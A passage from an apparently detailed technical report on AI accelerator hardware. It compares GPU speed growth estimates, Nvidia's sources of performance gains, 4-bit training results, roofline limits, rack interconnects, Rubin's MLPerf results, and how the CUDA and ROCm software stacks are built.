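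Rahman's figure of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic corresponds to a doubling every 2.3 years. Over ten years, that gives a 22-fold gain, compared with 127-fold at 62% a year.

One reason for the gap is the choice of chips. Rahman's sample includes chips from several makers. Epoch AI's database includes GPUs and TPUs that have been used to train a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for machine learning, along with other chips clearly designed for it. Desktop cards and rarely used chips therefore count as much as Nvidia's best sellers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise this, although they don't weight their own chips by sales either.

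The two groups also treat tensor cores differently. Rahman leaves them out of the trend and mentions them as an additional improvement, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to tensor-core speeds as soon as chips have them. The P100 had a 16-bit peak of 21 trillion FLOP/s, and its successor, the V100, reached about 31 trillion with its CUDA cores and 125 trillion with its tensor cores. Tracking CUDA cores separately therefore gives a rise of about 50%, while switching to tensor-core speeds gives a sixfold rise.

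Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for pooling because Nvidia can fit more of one kind of core on a chip only by giving up some of the other. Pooling seems right for describing what AI developers got, since nobody who bought a V100 to train a network would have left its tensor cores idle. The pooled rate is riskier as a forecast, because it includes a one-time jump from the introduction of tensor cores.

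Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss an even lower estimate of 23% growth a year, by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues. Their data cover mobile and desktop GPUs as well as data-centre ones, and include only 32-bit speeds without tensor cores.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, by Moore's law | 41% | 2.0 | 32-fold |
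| 32-bit speed, GPUs of all classes, no tensor cores | 23% | 3.3 | 8-fold |
| 16-bit speed, AI chips from several makers, no tensor cores | 36% | 2.3 | 22-fold |
| 16-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 62% | 1.43 | 127-fold |
| 32-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 51% | 1.67 | 63-fold |
| 64-bit speed, Nvidia GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 | 29-fold |
| Speed in the shortest format available, by Huang's figures | 138% | 0.8 | 5,800-fold |

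All the speeds in the table are theoretical peaks. Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly, and the fastest chips have also become more expensive.

### Where the thousandfold gain came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, breaks down the gain from the K20X, a 2012 Kepler chip with a peak of 3.94 trillion FLOP/s, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion operations per second. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the series to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

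| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Shortcut for zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the two speeds | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The factors multiply to almost exactly the right totals, but Dally may have obtained the 12.5 for instructions by dividing 1,000 by the other three factors, which would guarantee a match. The slides also list the energy each instruction uses, which provides a separate check.

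Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. By Dally's figures this costs about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), adjusted to a single manufacturing process. One 16-bit multiply-and-add costs only 1.5, so a chip that issues an instruction for each one spends 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. The V100's matrix instruction does 64 multiply-and-adds at once. They cost 110 picojoules together, and the overhead is still 30:

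$$\frac{30+1.5}{1}=31.5\ \text{pJ each}, \qquad \frac{30+110}{64}\approx 2.2\ \text{pJ each}$$

That is a 14-fold saving, so a factor of 12.5 is plausible. Using less energy per operation can make a chip faster, because power and heat limit how much arithmetic it can do at once.

Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, although going from 32 bits to 8 makes the numbers only four times shorter. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he explained that this factor reflects energy. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the steps to a quarter. In the 2023 slides, an 8-bit whole-number multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, which is 15.5 times as much. The energy used for addition falls only roughly in proportion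 to the number of bits.

The Next Platform splits the same 1,000-fold gain into a factor of four for shorter formats, 2.5 for manufacturing and 100 for architecture. This matches Dally's split, except that it counts as architecture a factor of four that Dally credits to formats. Dally's factors of 12.5 for instructions and 2 for the shortcut for zeros multiply to 25, and the extra factor of four brings that to 100. Shorter formats account for a factor of four if one counts only how much faster the same chip runs with shorter numbers, or 16 if one also counts the room and power that smaller multipliers free up for more of them.

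The small factor for manufacturing also depends on the method, since Dally measures it by performance per watt. He says that the chips' wiring shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between Kepler and Blackwell, although the process names, "28 nanometre" and "4 nanometre", suggest a factor of seven. But each Blackwell die has nearly 15 times as many transistors as the Kepler die, and Nvidia couldn't have fitted so many tensor cores without them. Rahman lists rising transistor counts first among the causes of progress. A factor of three is probably fair for what better manufacturing would have done for an unchanged design, but it understates what manufacturing contributed by making new designs possible.

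Dally's charts also show how much the headline figure depends on the start and end years. An earlier version, in slides hosted by the Association for Computing Machinery, showed a 317-fold gain in eight years, ending with the A100. That gain, the 5,000-fold gain in 12 years and the 1,000-fold gain in ten all amount to speeds roughly doubling every year. Huang's 1,000-fold gain in eight years is steeper because it leaves out 2012 to 2016, when the speeds on Dally's chart rose only about fivefold.

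### Gains that are nearly used up

Making instructions more complex can't improve the chips much further. Dally said in Singapore that the overhead of current GPUs is down to about 11%, so removing all of it would save roughly a tenth of the energy.

Skipping zeros also gave a one-time gain. A further gain would need hardware that exploits matrices with even more zeros, or zeros in the incoming values as well as the weights. Dally lists both as future directions, but he also admitted that several published ideas for exploiting zeros turned out badly because irregular patterns are hard for hardware to handle efficiently.

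Better manufacturing will probably keep improving chips slowly. A factor of three in 12 years is under 10% a year, and Dally sees diminishing returns from future processes. Nvidia can also put more dies in a package, though Dally said of Blackwell's second die that "we kind of cheated a little bit". Adding dies uses more silicon and power instead of getting more computation from the same amount.

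Most of the improvement from the H100 to the B200 came from using fewer bits per number and adding a second die. Nvidia's advertised peak rose fivefold, from 4,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second. Halving the bits and doubling the dies accounts for a factor of four, which leaves only a 25% gain from everything else in two years. Blackwell Ultra then raised the dense 4-bit peak from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s but left the 16-bit peak unchanged. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit on Blackwell and six times as fast on Blackwell Ultra, which implies a 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s on both.

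Rubin is evidence that chips are still getting faster at a fixed number format. Its peak dense 4-bit throughput is three and a half times Blackwell's with the same number of dies, mostly because it has more SMs and its tensor cores do more per cycle. But Blackwell Ultra shows that faster 4-bit arithmetic no longer implies faster 16-bit arithmetic. How much developers gain from the newest chips therefore depends increasingly on whether 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough for their work.

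### Is 4-bit arithmetic good enough?

In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. To represent other sizes, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, for example, dividing by a scale factor of 0.02 gives 6. A value of 0.09 becomes 4.5, which the chip rounds to 4, equivalent to 0.08. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Because the scale factor takes 8 bits, each number takes 4.5 bits on average. The whole matrix also shares one further scale factor.

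Trained models work well in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a model in NVFP4 with the same model in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. On 12 of 13 benchmark measures, the scores differ by less than two points, and some are higher in NVFP4. The exception is Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the score falls from 24.4 in BF16 to 22.1 in NVFP4.

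Training is harder because it makes a huge number of small adjustments to the weights. If the chip always rounds a small adjustment down to zero, the model never learns from it. Nvidia's 2025 method therefore rounds the adjustment signals at random, so that 2.3 has a 70% chance of becoming 2 and a 30% chance of becoming 3, which is right on average. It also spreads unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding, so they don't force all the small values in a block to zero.

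Nvidia used this method to train a 4-bit model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was two to three points worse on coding tests, a gap Nvidia suspects may be noise.

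Nvidia has since used the method on a much larger scale. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To check whether the lower precision had hurt the model, Nvidia's researchers copied it at three points during training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. The reported average gap was below 0.4%. But each copy had already been through trillions of tokens of 4-bit training, so the test would not detect any lasting harm done before the split. It shows that 4-bit training is stable at this size, but not that a model trained in 16 bits from the start would have been only 0.4% better.

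In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit and BF16 training more directly, using smaller models. They trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens each, once in BF16 and once with an improved 4-bit method. The final loss with the 4-bit method was about 1.2% higher for the smaller model and 0.8% higher for the larger one. They also found short tests misleading, because some of the worse methods looked better at first and the ranking settled only after well over 150 billion tokens.

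None of these runs used 4-bit arithmetic for everything. In the 12-billion-weight model, about 16% of the linear layers (the ones that multiply by a matrix of weights) stayed in BF16, and so did other sensitive parts, such as the step that weighs up earlier words. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The exceptions reduce the gain in speed. Suppose 15% of the work in the linear layers stays at 16 bits and the other 85% runs four times as fast:

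$$\frac{1}{0.15+0.85/4}\approx 2.8$$

The layers then run 2.8 times as fast, not four times.

Research on even shorter formats is less encouraging. *QuEST* (2025) compared training with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits to find which is best for a model that has to fit in a given amount of memory. A 1-bit model can have four times as many weights as a 4-bit model in the same memory, but 4 bits was best once the training run was large enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that beyond a certain amount, more training data makes a low-precision model worse, and that the best number of bits rises with computing power. If this holds for the largest training runs, they will be the last to benefit from shorter formats.

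Dally is more optimistic, and said in Singapore that formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits", hinting at plans for future GPUs. One option is to store logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and reduces the worst rounding error in Dally's 4-bit example from 13% to 9%. But even if shorter formats work, the savings will shrink. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would take 2.5 bits per number instead of 4.5, which doesn't quite halve the memory. Tensor cores also add up the products in higher precision, and a shorter input format saves little on that step.

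The 2024 slides predict another tenfold gain in energy efficiency from better number formats, more zeros and less data movement. An Nvidia test chip has already reached 96 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure. However, it used 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, half of its inputs were zero, and it ran at its lowest voltage, where a chip is slow. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates will continue, because shorter formats and extra dies are short-term solutions. Their case is stronger for formats than for chips as a whole. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit, but Rubin's gain over Blackwell needed no shorter format.

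Dally estimates that the computing needed to train a leading model grew ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Even by Nvidia's generous count, a single GPU became only 5,000 times as fast, and developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by using many more GPUs at once.

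## Why delivered speed falls short of peak speed

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. When it generates a reply for a single user, it delivers at most about 3 trillion FLOP/s, because its tensor cores spend nearly all their time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. During training, the same chip can come much closer to its peak. Estimating a chip's real speed therefore requires knowing its workload as well as its specifications.

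### The roofline model

The roofline model, which *GQLA* (2026) credits to Williams and colleagues (2009), gives an upper limit on a program's speed. The limit depends on the chip's peak speed, its memory bandwidth and the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the program does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

$$\text{delivered speed} \le \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth}\times\text{operations per byte})$$

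On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit climbs in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner lies where the two terms are equal. The H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so its corner is at:

$$\frac{989\times10^{12}}{3.35\times10^{12}}\approx 295\ \text{FLOP per byte}$$

A program that performs fewer than 295 operations per byte is memory-bound, so it would gain from faster memory but not from faster arithmetic. The reverse is true above 295, where the program is compute-bound.

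Take the product of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices again, with 16-bit numbers that fill two bytes each. The chip reads two matrices and writes one:

$$\frac{2\times 8{,}192^3\ \text{FLOP}}{3\times 8{,}192^2\times 2\ \text{bytes}}\approx 2{,}731\ \text{FLOP per byte}$$

That is far above 295, so the limit is the full 989 trillion FLOP/s. The arithmetic takes at least 1.1 milliseconds and moving the data only 0.12, and the chip can do both at once. (This assumes that it fetches each number from HBM only once and keeps it in local memory for as long as it needs it. Much of the skill in writing a good kernel goes into getting close to that.)

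Now suppose the H100 runs a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, or 16 gigabytes, for one user. For each new token, it reads every weight and uses it in a single multiply-and-add. This is two operations for every two bytes, or one per byte, so the limit drops to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of the peak. Reading the weights takes 16 / 3,350 seconds, or 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed. The chip therefore can't produce more than about 209 tokens per second.

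*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar range of one to two operations per byte for generating text this way. Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the model can use each weight for many of them at once. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), the main phase of training is also compute-bound.

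Companies that run chatbots get more out of each chip by batching, which means generating replies to many users at the same time. With 32 users, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 32 times, so the intensity rises to 32. By this reasoning about 295 users would be enough to reach the peak, but each conversation also has data of its own. For every earlier token, the model stores numbers that it has to read again whenever it adds a new one. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) includes them in its formula for the shortest possible time per token:

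$$t_{\min}=\frac{\text{bytes of weights}+\text{bytes stored for earlier tokens}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size used above, the stored numbers take up about 131 kilobytes per token, or roughly a gigabyte for an 8,000-token conversation. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and about 60 such conversations. It could then produce up to 2,500 tokens per second in total, 13 times as many as for one user, but its tensor cores would still be busy only about 5% of the time.

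Shorter number formats also help. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes the chip has to read, which doubles the limit on tokens per second for a single user. But the chip's peak speed also doubles, so the chip runs no closer to its peak than before.

The H20-3e, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, shows how misleading peak speed can be. By *GQLA*'s figures, its peak is about a seventh of the H800's. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same 16-bit peak and memory bandwidth. But the H20-3e has faster memory, and its corner is at only 31 operations per byte, which implies roughly 148 trillion FLOP/s and 4.8 terabytes per second. For a single user of the 8-billion-weight model, its limit is 300 tokens per second, compared with 209 for the H800. At 100 operations per byte, the H800 has the higher limit, because it is still memory-bound at 335 trillion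 FLOP/s while the H20-3e is compute-bound at 148 trillion. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that such switches make performance hard to predict from one GPU generation to the next.

### Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic

Across the 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size doubled every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41 years. The ratio of peak speed to memory bandwidth therefore grew by about a third each year. That ratio is the minimum number of operations a program must do per byte moved from memory to reach peak speed. It rose from 29 for the P100 of 2016 to 295 for the H100, which has 47 times the peak speed but less than five times the bandwidth.

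Memory would have fallen further behind without HBM, which sends data over thousands of lines, each slower than the few hundred in ordinary graphics memory. The P100 has 4,096 data lines carrying 1.43 billion bits per second each, for a total of 732 gigabytes per second. The best Nvidia card of the previous design, the M10, has 333 gigabytes per second shared among several dies, so the improvement per chip was even greater. Capacity fell at first, from the M10's 32 gigabytes to the P100's 16. Since then, HBM's bandwidth has grown by 27% a year and its capacity by 32%, each about 14 percentage points faster than for graphics memory.

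### Below the roofline

The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can fall well below it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared an H100 with an L40S, a cheaper Nvidia card with less than half the memory bandwidth. Each card ran a 3-billion-weight model in 32-bit arithmetic, generating 32 replies at a time. The H100 should be faster according to the roofline, but the L40S matched or beat it on four of the five kinds of layer, and both delivered only 11 to 18 trillion FLOP/s.

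According to the paper, the multiplications were too small. A GPU divides the result of a multiplication into rectangular tiles and distributes them among its SMs, and these layers produced too few tiles to keep the H100's SMs busy. The H100 was faster on the model's last layer, which has 128,256 outputs and so produces plenty of tiles.

Heat is another limit. Nvidia calculates its peak speeds at the boost clock. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a GPU can hold that clock rate only for a limited time before it exceeds its rated power and has to slow down. The rated power of Nvidia's top GPUs has risen from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300, or 8.6% a year. Across all 102 GPUs, it grew only 4.6% a year, partly because a standard plug-in card can't draw much more than 300 watts.

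Peak arithmetic speed has grown far faster than power use. The B300 uses 6.4 times as much power as the C870 but has about 6,400 times its peak speed for 16-bit work, or about 1,000 times as much per watt. Even so, 72 B300s are together rated at 79 kilowatts.

### From the chip to the rack

Splitting a large model across many GPUs gives it more memory and more bandwidth. Even if one Blackwell GPU could hold all 1,000 gigabytes of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, reading them once at 8 terabytes per second would take 125 milliseconds. If 72 GPUs each read their own share at the same time, the read takes 1.7 milliseconds. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results in every layer, and slow links between them can cancel out the gain.

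Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs through switches, so each GPU can reach any other at full speed. The version in Rubin carries 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, or 1.8 in each direction, according to Nvidia (2026). Data travels between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet instead (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). A port on Nvidia's current InfiniBand switches carries 0.1 terabytes per second in each direction.

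This gap matters most for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Each layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, so in every layer almost any GPU may have to send data to any other. If all the GPUs share one NVLink network, that traffic avoids the slower links.

For years, NVLink usually connected eight GPUs in one server. The NVL72 is a rack the size of a large refrigerator, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes how NVLink switches connect all 72 GPUs. Buyers now order and compare whole racks because a GPU's speed on a large model depends heavily on the GPUs connected to it.

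AMD's Helios rack also has 72 GPUs (MI455X). It uses UALink instead of NVLink. UALink is an open standard that several companies developed together, and Helios runs it over Ethernet hardware. AMD gives the rack's total link bandwidth as 260 terabytes per second, which is 3.6 per GPU, the same as Rubin.

Google uses a different design for its pods, the large groups of linked TPUs on which it trains models. In a TPU v4 pod, each chip has direct links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are joined, and optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips. This design extends to thousands of chips, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others. In a pod of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is 24 links away. The design works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in many training methods, but it suits mixture-of-experts traffic less well.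 The number of chips in a pod is therefore not directly comparable with the number of GPUs in an NVLink rack.

### Rubin in the November 2026 training tests

MLPerf Training is a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons. They measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, so they capture memory, links and software as well as arithmetic. The round of November 2026 was the first to include Rubin. Nvidia compares it with the GB300 NVL72, the equivalent rack of Blackwell Ultra chips:

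| Test | Kind of work | GPUs | Rubin's gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | language model, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | language model, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | language model | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | adapting a finished language model | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | image generator | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
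| DLRMv4 | recommendation system | 128 | 1.4 |

Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is 35 petaFLOP/s and Blackwell Ultra's is 15, a ratio of 2.3. None of the seven gains reaches that. A gain of 1.5 is what one would expect if 4-bit arithmetic had taken up 58% of the time on the older chips and nothing else had become faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.42+0.58/2.33}\approx 1.5$$

Other parts of the system did improve, so the true share is probably smaller. The two weakest results, for reinforcement learning and recommendation systems, are unsurprising because neither workload depends on arithmetic alone. Reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text, and recommendation systems spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables.

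The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03. These times cover a tiny part of a real training run. The Rubin result amounts to 71 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on older chips to train the full model.

Adding more GPUs worked well up to this size. Koparkar reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency was lower on a much larger system. In the June round, Nvidia needed 2.02 minutes for the same test with 8,192 GB300s. That is four times as fast as 1,024 of them in November, with eight times as many GPUs, or an efficiency of about 50%. If the software improved between the rounds, the June efficiency was somewhat lower than this. However, such a short test may exaggerate the loss, since fixed steps such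 as starting up take a larger share of two minutes than of two months. Nvidia's fastest DeepSeek-V3 time in November came from 10,240 GB300s, and it has published no Rubin result at that scale.

Nvidia chose these comparisons, and it was the only company whose chips appeared in all seven tests. Google (2026) published 10 results, some on its seventh-generation TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs. Software can also matter as much as a new chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in September's MLPerf inference round, a Rubin system was 1.95 times as fast as a GB300 one, but better software alone had made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast since the previous round. An AMD cluster led one of the September tests with 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's largest entries had 288, so rankings by total speed depend partly on system size.

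Nvidia also advertises a much larger gain, more than tenfold, in tokens per watt. It comes from a provisional result in a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, with a model called Kimi K3 and a requirement of at least 50 tokens per second for each user. The details that Koparkar gives in a footnote are revealing:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
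| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |

Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens per GPU, though no specification of the chip has improved by nearly that much. But Rubin handled 32 requests per GPU and the GB300 only one, so the GB300 got almost no benefit from batching. The older system could probably handle many more users if each accepted a slower reply, which would narrow the gap. The table also shows about 3.2 kilowatts per Rubin GPU and 1.25 per GB300. Nvidia compares training speed per GPU, not per watt. If the power ratio is similar in training, doubling the speed per GPU would save no energy.

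### Rubin in production

Nvidia's Ian Buck said at a conference in Washington on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). At 72 GPUs per rack, 1,000 racks hold 72,000 GPUs, which need 576,000 stacks of HBM. If Rubin's peak speed at 8-bit precision is half its peak at 4-bit, these GPUs add about 630,000 H100-equivalents a month. Three months at that rate would equal nearly two-thirds of everything Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

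Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin production ramp as the fastest in its history. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* put Rubin at about 20% of the company's data-centre revenue for the quarter in which shipments began. Cloud companies already rent out the racks. The timing of the next, larger rack, the Kyber NVL144 (not the rack Nvidia called NVL144 in 2025), is less certain. Nvidia said in July that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that Huang did not address rumours of a delay from 2027 to 2028.

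## How the proprietary and open software stacks are built

In PyTorch, a developer can multiply two matrices on a GPU with three lines of Python:

```python
a = torch.randn(8192, 8192, dtype=torch.float16, device="cuda")
b = torch.randn(8192, 8192, dtype=torch.float16, device="cuda")
c = a @ b
```

The first two lines fill two matrices with random 16-bit numbers in the GPU's memory, and the third multiplies them. Several layers of software lie between that line and the chip. Who controls those layers largely determines how easily the developer could switch to another maker's chips.

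### One multiplication on CUDA

PyTorch first checks where the two matrices are and what number format they use. They are on a CUDA device, so it calls Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which picks a kernel. Anyone can read PyTorch's part of this process because it is open source, but cuBLAS is closed source.

Nvidia compiled the cuBLAS kernels before shipping the library, so no compiler needs to run when a program calls them. Developers who write their own kernels do need a compiler, and they usually write in CUDA C++, which is C++ with additions for GPUs. *HETGPU* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's tools translate this code first into PTX, an intermediate code for an idealised Nvidia GPU, and then into SASS, the machine code of a real one.

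A program can contain both PTX and SASS. If it has no SASS for the computer's GPU, the driver compiles the PTX at run time, which is how a program from 2020 can run on a chip from 2026. Nvidia publishes a full manual for PTX but documents SASS only sparsely.

Once cuBLAS has picked its kernel, the CUDA runtime passes the driver the addresses of the matrices and the number of threads to start. The driver puts a launch command in a queue, the GPU reads it and spreads the threads over its SMs, and the tensor cores do the arithmetic. Meanwhile, the Python program keeps running and waits only when it needs the result. The runtime and most of the driver are closed-source, although in 2022 Nvidia published the source of the part that runs in the Linux kernel.

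### The same multiplication on ROCm

The three lines also run unchanged on an AMD GPU, including the word "cuda", which the ROCm version of PyTorch kept so that existing scripts would work. This version calls one of AMD's open-source matrix libraries, such as hipBLASLt, instead of cuBLAS. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* describes a new tool that times hipBLASLt's kernels on the matrix sizes a customer uses and then favours the fastest. Customers can run the tool on their own machines, so AMD never sees their models.

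AMD's compiler for new kernels is built on LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts. It produces LLVM's intermediate code and then machine code, for which AMD publishes manuals. ROCm programs usually ship as machine code for a list of specific chips, without a long-lived intermediate version like PTX, so they often have to be rebuilt for a new AMD chip.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
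| Framework | PyTorch: open | PyTorch: open |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS: closed | hipBLASLt, rocBLAS: open |
| Compiler | nvcc: closed, with parts from LLVM | LLVM-based: open |
| Intermediate code | PTX: public manual | LLVM's own: open |
| Machine code | SASS: sparsely documented | public manuals |
| Runtime | closed | open |
| Driver | partly open on Linux | open on Linux |
| Firmware on the chip | closed | mostly closed |

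Nvidia publishes the source code of some important libraries, including NCCL, which moves data between GPUs during training. AMD bases its own version, RCCL, on Nvidia's code, and ROCm 10 brings it up to date with NCCL 2.30.4.

### Four meanings of "open"

People may call software open because they can read its source code, because its licence lets them change and redistribute it, because several organisations share control of its development, or because it runs on chips from several makers.

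| Software | Readable source | Free licence | Shared governance | Several makers' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | small parts | small parts | no | no |
| ROCm | yes | yes | no | only code written in HIP |
| PyTorch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TorchTPU | yes | yes | Google with Meta | no |

(HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA C++, and TorchTPU connects PyTorch to Google's chips.)

CUDA costs nothing to download, but it doesn't have a free licence in this sense. AboutCode's database of software licences classes CUDA's licence, the *License Agreement for NVIDIA Software Development Kits v12.8*, as "Proprietary Free". Developers can read some of CUDA's source code, such as the header files that C++ programs include, but Nvidia's terms restrict what they may do with it.

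ROCm is open source, but AMD decides what goes into it. At one point AMD dropped ROCm support for its Vega graphics cards, while Nvidia, as Neowin pointed out, still supported GPUs from 2015 in its proprietary stack. Vega owners were free to maintain the software themselves, but few people have the time or skill to do that.

PyTorch is open in all four senses. Meta originally developed it, and the Linux Foundation now manages it (Chang and Hsiao, *Google reportedly launches TorchTPU project to boost TPU compatibility with PyTorch*).

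An Nvidia customer looking for cheaper chips mainly needs software that runs on hardware from several makers, and may not care whether the source is public. An open-source licence is more useful to a country that fears losing access to American software, because it can keep and modify the copies it already has.

### How CUDA gained its lead

TechSpot's *Open source project is making strides in bringing CUDA to non-Nvidia GPUs* dates the introduction of CUDA to 2006, and the first full release followed in 2007. Before then, scientists using a GPU for calculations had to express them as graphics operations, for example by storing numbers as pixel colours. CUDA let them write code close to ordinary C.

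CUDA's first release included cuBLAS and a library for Fourier transforms, which many fields of science and engineering use. A physicist could replace a few library calls and get a faster program without writing any kernels. CUDA also ran on gaming cards that many students already owned. Nvidia supported university courses, and an early textbook on GPU programming, published in 2010, used CUDA.

Developers were already using CUDA when the deep-learning boom began. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start it, ran on two Nvidia gaming cards using kernels that one of its creators had written in CUDA. In 2014, Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, and the main frameworks adopted it.

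Outsiders have since added a great deal of code. Academic researchers started FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, the step in which a language model weights earlier words by relevance. Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, count more than 70,000 lines of code in FlashAttention, mostly CUDA. FlashInfer, another attention library, has 51,000 lines and runs only on recent Nvidia chips. A competitor to Nvidia therefore has to match this outside software as well as Nvidia's own.

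### From ROCm 1.0 to ROCm 10

AMD released ROCm 1.0 in April 2016, nine years after the first full release of CUDA. ROCm 1.0 consisted of a C++ compiler and HIP, and AMD aimed it at scientific supercomputing. PyTorch began offering ready-made packages for ROCm in 2021.

ROCm was awkward to install for a long time. AMD admits that users had to get the main packages, the driver and the data-centre tools from different places, each with its own naming and instructions. Windows had a separate package, the HIP SDK, with its own release schedule.

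AMD has addressed this with TheRock, an open-source system that builds and tests all of ROCm together. It reached production use in ROCm 7.14. AMD then skipped versions 8 and 9 and released ROCm 10 in August 2026 to mark ROCm's tenth anniversary. The new version supports data-centre accelerators, graphics cards and the GPUs inside laptop processors, on Windows and Linux, and replaces the HIP SDK. AMD plans a release roughly every six weeks. Support for laptops and graphics cards lets students learn ROCm on machines they already own, as an earlier generation did with CUDA.

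AMD's largest investment in ROCm 10 went into the libraries that connect GPUs, which AMD says still have gaps it wants to close compared with Nvidia's. AMD generally copies the functions of Nvidia's libraries. This makes it easier for customers to switch, but AMD can match a new function only after Nvidia has released it.

### Translating the source code with HIP

HIP looks almost the same as CUDA C++. The CUDA function `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`, and `cudaMemcpy`, which copies data, becomes `hipMemcpy`. A tool called hipify makes these replacements automatically, and AMD's compiler then builds the result. HIP code also compiles for Nvidia GPUs, so a developer can maintain one version for both. Ringlein and colleagues mention a fork of FlashAttention for AMD chips that uses hipify.

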